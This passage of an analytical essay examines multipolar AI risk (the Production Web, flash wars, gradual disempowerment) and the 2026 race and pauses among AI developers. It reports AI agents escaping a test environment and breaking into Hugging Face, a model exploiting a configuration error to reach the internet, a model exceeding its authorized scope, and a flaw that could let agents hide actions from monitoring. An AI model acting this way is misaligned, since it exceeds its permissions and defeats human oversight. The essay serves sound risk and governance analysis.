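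Christiano asked why, if America and China both made widgets, the two widget industries would cooperate better than the two countries do. He argued that an American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, and that the market would favour companies that sold their methods instead. Critch answered that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, because they would negotiate quickly and creatively.

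That answer does not explain the subculture's advantage, because two companies run for human benefit could make the same deal. Christiano's argument was stronger in this part of the exchange. A selection argument has to identify something that the winners can do and the losers cannot, such as speeding, which puts one of the ten firms 3 ahead of a careful rival. Caring little about people gives a company such an advantage only if caring about them takes a lot of resources, and Critch had already agreed that it would take few in the long run.

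*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains a faster version of the Production Web in which machines do cooperate at humanity's expense. A company releases free software for automated bargaining, and within months organizations without human managers are trading with almost every major company. They win people over with free houses and food. Three of these organizations then start covering the Earth with factories and avoid a war by dividing the planet among themselves. The machines are excellent at bargaining, but their agreements leave humans out. Critch writes that the machines' real objectives are opaque and came from training for productive business, so Christiano could reply that they were misaligned from the start.

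### A few governments with honest advisers

Carl Shulman, who had worked on the *Racing to the Precipice* model with Armstrong and Bostrom, thought governments would intervene before boards lost control. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together accounted for more than $40 trillion of a world economy above $130 trillion, and China for more than $14 trillion, and that the AI industry was even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including them, and a handful of governments could then agree to slow down.

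Honest warnings can change the kind of problem the leaders face. One firm among ten can speed alone, gain 2 and cause no catastrophe. But if either of two powers would destroy both by racing, neither can gain by racing while the other holds back, so each only has to be confident that the other understands the danger. Warnings help less if racing brings a small chance of disaster and a large chance of victory. Shulman conceded that America and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. He also noted that bargaining would be harder if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

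Critch's "flash war" stories describe a catastrophe that leaders don't choose. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons and threaten annihilation if attacked. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other human officers read its reports and have public orders to retaliate. In both versions a system malfunctions and the war kills everyone. Critch accepts that one could call this an accident and that better detectors would help, but he considers answering threats with threats an equally essential cause.

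If each country's system has a 0.5 percent chance of a fatal false alarm every year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is 39 percent. Systems ten times as reliable would reduce that chance to 5 percent. An agreement to wait for confirmation before retaliating might reduce the risk as much without improving the detectors.

A commenter adapted these stories into a counterexample to Shulman's view. In the counterexample, leaders put AI systems in charge of military decisions because they wrongly believe the systems are good at making them. The systems are mostly aligned but bad at bargaining. They commit their countries to instant retaliation, explain this to the leaders, and sincerely recommend it as the safest policy. A crisis then triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to stop it.

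Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems. He expected an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons to at least be able to forecast the risk of a war. The commenter replied that leaders might see the systems do well at other tasks and assume they could forecast that risk too. Even if leaders could take back control, they might not dare to in the middle of a war. The counterexample shows that honesty is not enough without competence, but it doesn't show that better cooperation is the only remedy, since testing the systems' forecasts before trusting them would also help.

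Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that America and China would not race to the bottom in giving up control of their AI. Critch himself thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that, within the century, two or more cultures would keep giving up control of their technology until humans died out against their will. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 percent at most. He said both of his estimates had fallen considerably over the previous three years, as computer scientists discussed the dangers more openly and governments began to press for regulation.

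These numbers are estimates of how many powers would take part in the catastrophe, not of what would prevent it. Shulman also thought a disaster involving AI from several companies or countries was a substantial possibility, but he thought reasonably good alignment would eliminate a large majority of the risk. If it eliminated two thirds of Critch's 10 percent, about 3 percent would remain. Critch's estimate is therefore compatible with either intervention.

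### What both sides accepted

Rohin Shah observed that the Production Web story needs both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that it would stop being plausible if either became much less serious. Critch agreed. Both failures would then be but-for causes of the catastrophe. Christiano and Critch agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining and that better cooperation would help with many dangers. Christiano also agreed that commercial incentives might not produce safe systems, because customers would be fairly happy with misaligned ones that appeared to do a good job.

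People who agree on all this can still disagree about what to work on. Suppose a catastrophe requires both failures, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of happening, so the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent. Suppose also that a year of research could cut either the chance of an alignment failure to 40 percent or the chance of a coordination failure to 45 percent. The first would lower the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent and the second to 22.5 percent. Alignment research would then be the better use of the year, although neither failure is the deeper cause. Shah leaned towards alignment for technical researchers, but thought the difference mattered less than which subject a person found more interesting.

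The two failures are probably linked. Shulman thought competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Kosoy wanted safety measures to reduce capability as little as possible, because aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. Reducing competition could therefore prevent alignment failures, and alignment that sacrifices less capability would make competition less dangerous.

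### When institutions no longer need people

Christiano's calculation starts with someone who owns assets. Most people live mainly on wages, and a high savings rate will not help someone with no income. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including David Krueger, who objected to the division of AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse, argue that economies, cultures and states have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they depend on human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how humans could lose control without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a plot by AI systems.

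People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so companies have reason to look after people both as workers and as customers. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, companies no longer need people as workers, and people lose the income that makes companies need them as customers.

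Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human supervision to fall behind. They add that expectations can favor a switch to AI even before it is good enough to do the work. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it and employers will invest less in workers' skills, which makes the switch more attractive. Rules such as minimum wages and payroll taxes also make human workers expensive, while few equivalent costs apply to AI systems.

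In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich but lose their share of economic influence, like the owner who became 105 times richer while keeping only 1 percent of the original share. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms.

Culture has depended on people to sustain it. A harmful ideology can spread, but it tends to disappear if it ruins the communities that hold it. AI systems that write, recommend and consume content could keep such an ideology in circulation without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which could easily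 imitate it. The harm was small, and companies now usually correct the problem by training the persona out of their products.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even autocrats have a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. Suppose a government collects 80 percent of its revenue from workers. If half of them refuse to pay, it loses 40 percent of its income. If AI companies later supply 95 percent of the revenue and workers the other 5 percent, the same protest costs it 2.5 percent. Machines could also replace the police and soldiers who might have sided with the protesters.

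Oil-rich countries provide a rough test, because their governments can also fund themselves with revenue that takes few workers to produce. Several Gulf monarchies provide generous services and tax their citizens lightly, but give them little say in politics. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the government's dependence on workers that helped create them, at least for some decades. The test is rough because both kinds of country still need human soldiers, officials and doctors.

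These mechanisms can reinforce each other. A state might tax AI companies to protect people's incomes, but the companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

### Whether people would fight back

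A reply in the spirit of Christiano and Shulman is that honest AI systems would warn people while they still had jobs, votes and property. Protecting them would also be cheap. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, a 1 percent tax would raise a hundred times what the whole world produces today. People who understood this could write the tax into law before they lost the power to do so. The reply works only if ordinary people have their own AI advisers, about as capable as those of companies and governments, because a system perfectly loyal to a company has no reason to help the company's former employees.

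Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out the conflict such changes would provoke. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, treat technology as the driving force, and imagine a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that pressure from one institution would undermine resistance in the others. But Jedlička makes a better point about timing, which is that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when depositors empty a healthy bank because they believe it will fail. Workers who expect AI to replace them can strike while employers still need them. He uses "social singularity"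 for a break in social life caused by people expecting very advanced AI to arrive, and he thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from this break as well as from the technology itself.

Expectations can also weaken resistance. Someone who foresees the end of a profession may organize a strike or may just not train for it, and Kulveit and colleagues predict the second response. Jedlička makes a good case that the future could unfold in more ways than their scenario allows, but he does not show that the opposition would win, or that a violent conflict over AI would leave people better off. In Critch's third version of the Production Web, people demand a shutdown, but their governments find that they cannot achieve one without a civil war.

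*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It places much of the remedy late in the process, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. "Unintentional" describes the final outcome but not every step, since companies replace staff on purpose. Late remedies are also risky if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because people would be seeking an income from institutions that no longer needed them.

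### Causes and the cost of coordination

Several of these disagreements are about causes. Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether indifference to people gives a competitor a real advantage. Kulveit and colleagues separately claim that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them. Researchers could look for evidence on both questions, for example by comparing the performance of AI-run businesses under close and loose supervision, or by tracking what governments do as their revenue from taxing wages falls.

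Other disagreements are about how hard it is to reach and keep an agreement. Shulman and Critch both thought that competition could lead to disaster, but Shulman expected a few powerful governments to reach an agreement, while Critch expected the danger to grow in steps too small to prompt one. Shulman thought agreement was feasible because so few parties would be involved. That small number is less reassuring to people outside the agreement, since two governments could protect their own leaders and still neglect everyone else.

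Christiano and Shulman make a strong case that aligned systems would stop the Production Web as Critch described it, because the process kills the owners those systems serve. The case is much weaker for gradual disempowerment, in which owners might prosper for a long time while other people lose their influence. Alignment therefore helps most when the people who control the AI systems are among the victims.

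Both also assume that somebody has already built trustworthy AI systems. Shulman thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the humans developing AI, who would have to solve them without aligned superhuman advisers.

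## How the race among AI developers is explained, by those in it and by their critics

AI developers had known about that coordination problem for years. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter of a competitive race that would leave too little time for safety precautions. In 2026 executives and employees at the leading companies wrote that competition was making AI more dangerous, and asked governments to help slow everyone down. Critics replied that a few executives had chosen to race and could choose differently. The claims in this dispute are easier to test than those in the dispute over the Production Web, because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both held back some of their own work that year.

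### What the developers said

Anthropic wrote the systemic explanation into its own safety policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, the company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

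According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic changed its policy mainly because of a collective action problem. The level of risk depends on all the leading developers. If Anthropic stopped to add safeguards and the others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, which would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

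If every developer promises to pause only when it has a comfortable lead, nobody pauses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he pushed for the change and takes significant responsibility for it. He points out that earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but he accepts that the company had let people think it was binding itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who asks whether Anthropic broke its promises, notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. So even if competition explains why the old promise was hard to keep, particular people decided that it was no longer worth keeping.

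In July, employees of several rival companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. They wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that chief executives and chief scientists were among the first signatories. A day later, Nolan (2026) put the number of signatories above 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying it expected that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

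By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that point had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" and that developers had to improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had started to speed up the development of its successors and that, in July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

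### Two kinds of race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The executives' statements fit a slightly different situation, in which each would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, described the company's September pause as costly and said the company had acted without knowing what standards its rivals applied.

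The table shows both situations for two developers. The numbers are what one of them gets.

| What the developer does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Races, if winning is less attractive | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer scores 1 point more by racing whatever its rival does, so learning that the rival is holding back doesn't change its best choice. Only a rule or a penalty will help. If winning is less attractive, the developer should hold back whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Outside evaluators could then be enough without a rule or penalty, because they give each developer evidence of what the others are doing.

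Whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on what their executives believe. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Anyone who expects that should find winning a reckless race less attractive. An executive who thinks the danger is small, or that other people will bear most of it, is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

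### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), an early critique of race rhetoric, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the rhetoric as a danger separate from the race itself. People who believe they are in a race may neglect safety and stop cooperating, which gives their rivals a reason to do the same, so talking about a race can help to start one. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was ahead, but the warnings helped to justify building many more missiles, and the Soviet government later built more too.

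The argument works well in one of the two situations above and badly in the other. Suppose winning is less attractive and a developer thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to hold back. Holding back is then worth 2.8 on average and racing 2.4, so the developer holds back. If the rival's chief executive keeps saying that nobody can stop the race, and the developer's estimate falls to 40 percent, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so the developer races. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer would have raced whatever the chief executive said.

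In an essay published in January, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. But the same essay described humanity's coming "rite of passage" as "both turbulent and inevitable", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that Amodei commits himself to racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. The belief that rivals are unstoppable can presumably be self-fulfilling too, by helping to keep them going.

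Other critics think the rhetoric is self-serving. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applied equally to all companies would keep the leader ahead, but that benefit doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea. DuPont stood to profit from a worldwide limit on CFCs, which still protected the ozone layer.

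Karpf's explanation focuses less on individuals than his title suggests. He largely agrees with Amodei about why companies race, including that commercial incentives make the danger worse, and he thinks regulation can change those incentives. They disagree about whom to trust with slowing the companies down, and Karpf's main objection is to letting the industry police itself.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race. This objection is serious because the industry has so few leading companies. If three companies compete at the front, each is half of the competition that the other two face, so an executive who complains about competitive pressure also runs a company that puts much of that pressure on its rivals.

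Amodei replies that competition can also spread good practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he says that when new employees have chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to get the job. Amodei also concedes that being ahead gives a company more power to improve others' practices but speeds up the whole field.

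The November essay also shows that competition only partly explains Amodei's decisions. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If he is right, it is infeasible because of what other people would do. But he calls it undesirable partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes it can be built safely. These would be reasons to keep going even if every rival offered to stop. Competition may therefore explain why Anthropic develops AI as fast as it does, but its decision to develop AI at all also rests on its leaders' judgment about the benefits and risks.

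### What happened when companies slowed down

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. By mid-August it had also moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, so OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

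Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

These decisions show that a leading company can stop for days or weeks and stay among the leaders. They are weaker evidence that a company will make sacrifices for others. OpenAI had selfish reasons to contain agents that break into other people's computers, since it could face lawsuits and lose customers. A developer whose own model is out of control may bear most of the damage itself, unlike a firm that speeds in the ten-firm example, which leaves most of the damage to others.

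Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident prompted it. In November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from that month until at least January. It wanted to make the model harder to steal and better aligned. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But protecting a model from theft also protects the company's property, so even this delay was not purely for the public's benefit.

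The delay was small beside the recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. At the new speed, a year that included six weeks with no progress at all would still bring about 77 percent more progress than a full year at the old speed. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic continued smaller research projects, so progress did not stop completely.

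Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when the work is good enough. The post concedes that something was probably postponed, because the company had already mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also points out that Anthropic's new products kept appearing on schedule.

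Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced the delay, although funds that follow MSCI's stock indexes had to buy them that day anyway, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion by selling shares eleven days earlier. A six-week delay was very unlikely to bankrupt it, so it can't claim that it must race to survive. It argues instead, in its policy, that if it fell behind it would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic chose those goals, so the pressure it feels comes partly from its own ambitions.

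### What the rivals did

In August the technology writer M. G. Siegler compared the slowdown to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but added that the AI companies had no such formal agreement (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). The difference became clear on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 while OpenAI's training was suspended. Anthropic had probably prepared the release long before, so this doesn't show that it was taking advantage of the pause. But it didn't postpone the launch, even though Amodei had called for a slower pace ten days earlier.

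Other executives supported Amodei without promising to slow their research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also agreed, but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of the new models, but not from a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

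Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If companies can be trusted to do this, the critics are right that executives have a choice, and the industry may not need a common rule. But one company delaying a model it finds alarming does little to address Amodei's fear that the whole field is moving too fast for safety research to keep up.

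Restraint by a few companies has a limited effect, even if they are sincere. Suppose the two leading developers are four months ahead of everyone else. If both stopped work, the others would reach the same point four months later and carry on. If both worked at half speed, the others would catch up after eight months, when the leaders had made only four months' progress. Either way, the most advanced AI would arrive about four months late. The delay would be longer if the followers depend on copying the leaders, but it could easily fall short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

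The pauses partly support both explanations. A company can slow down for a few weeks without disaster, as the critics say, but the developers are right that a few companies acting alone would gain little time. It is too early to know how a company would behave if restraint put it at a serious disadvantage. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the safety work by January. If Anthropic did so after a rival had clearly overtaken it, that would be much better evidence that a company can hold back on its own than anything it did in 2026. If it hurried back to training for fear of the rival, the systemic explanation would gain support.

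### Remedies and their effects so far

Company promises are the easiest remedy to introduce, and some have changed behaviour. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. UA.News reported that dozens of engineers had already transferred from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than a hundred other employees were following. In a pilot review at OpenAI, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

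Embedding evaluators in an AI company starts as that company's own commitment, but it could change the competition itself if rivals believe what the evaluators report. The evaluators cannot make a company stop development. In its work at Anthropic, METR has so far reported publicly that development is speeding up, which is useful to know but doesn't slow it down.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance. The rule is too new to have a track record, but it would apply about 15 percent of the time if the company trained such a model every three months. Safety research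 is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It could make refusing inspection embarrassing for a signatory, but it doesn't change what a company earns by going faster. It is hard to point to anything a company has done because of the accord, since Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators more than two weeks before the signing.

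A binding law would apply even to companies that make no voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several American states already require developers to publish their safety practices, but argues that AI is advancing too fast for transparency to be enough. Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law with mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, but Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

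So far these are proposals, and the government is in a race of its own. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The political balance in Washington was about to shift when Amodei published his second essay, which may have made a law more likely, but no federal limit on the pace of development had yet changed what any company did.

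A national law would probably gain more time than restraint by two companies. But if Chinese developers did not slow down too, the delay would last only about as long as the American lead, which Amodei thinks is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Getting the year or two he wants would therefore probably require China's cooperation.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Agreement on how fast to develop AI looks much harder. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep restricting technology exports to China. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The channel could help prevent a "flash war" like those in Critch's stories, where a malfunction turns into a war, but it doesn't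 limit how fast either country develops AI.
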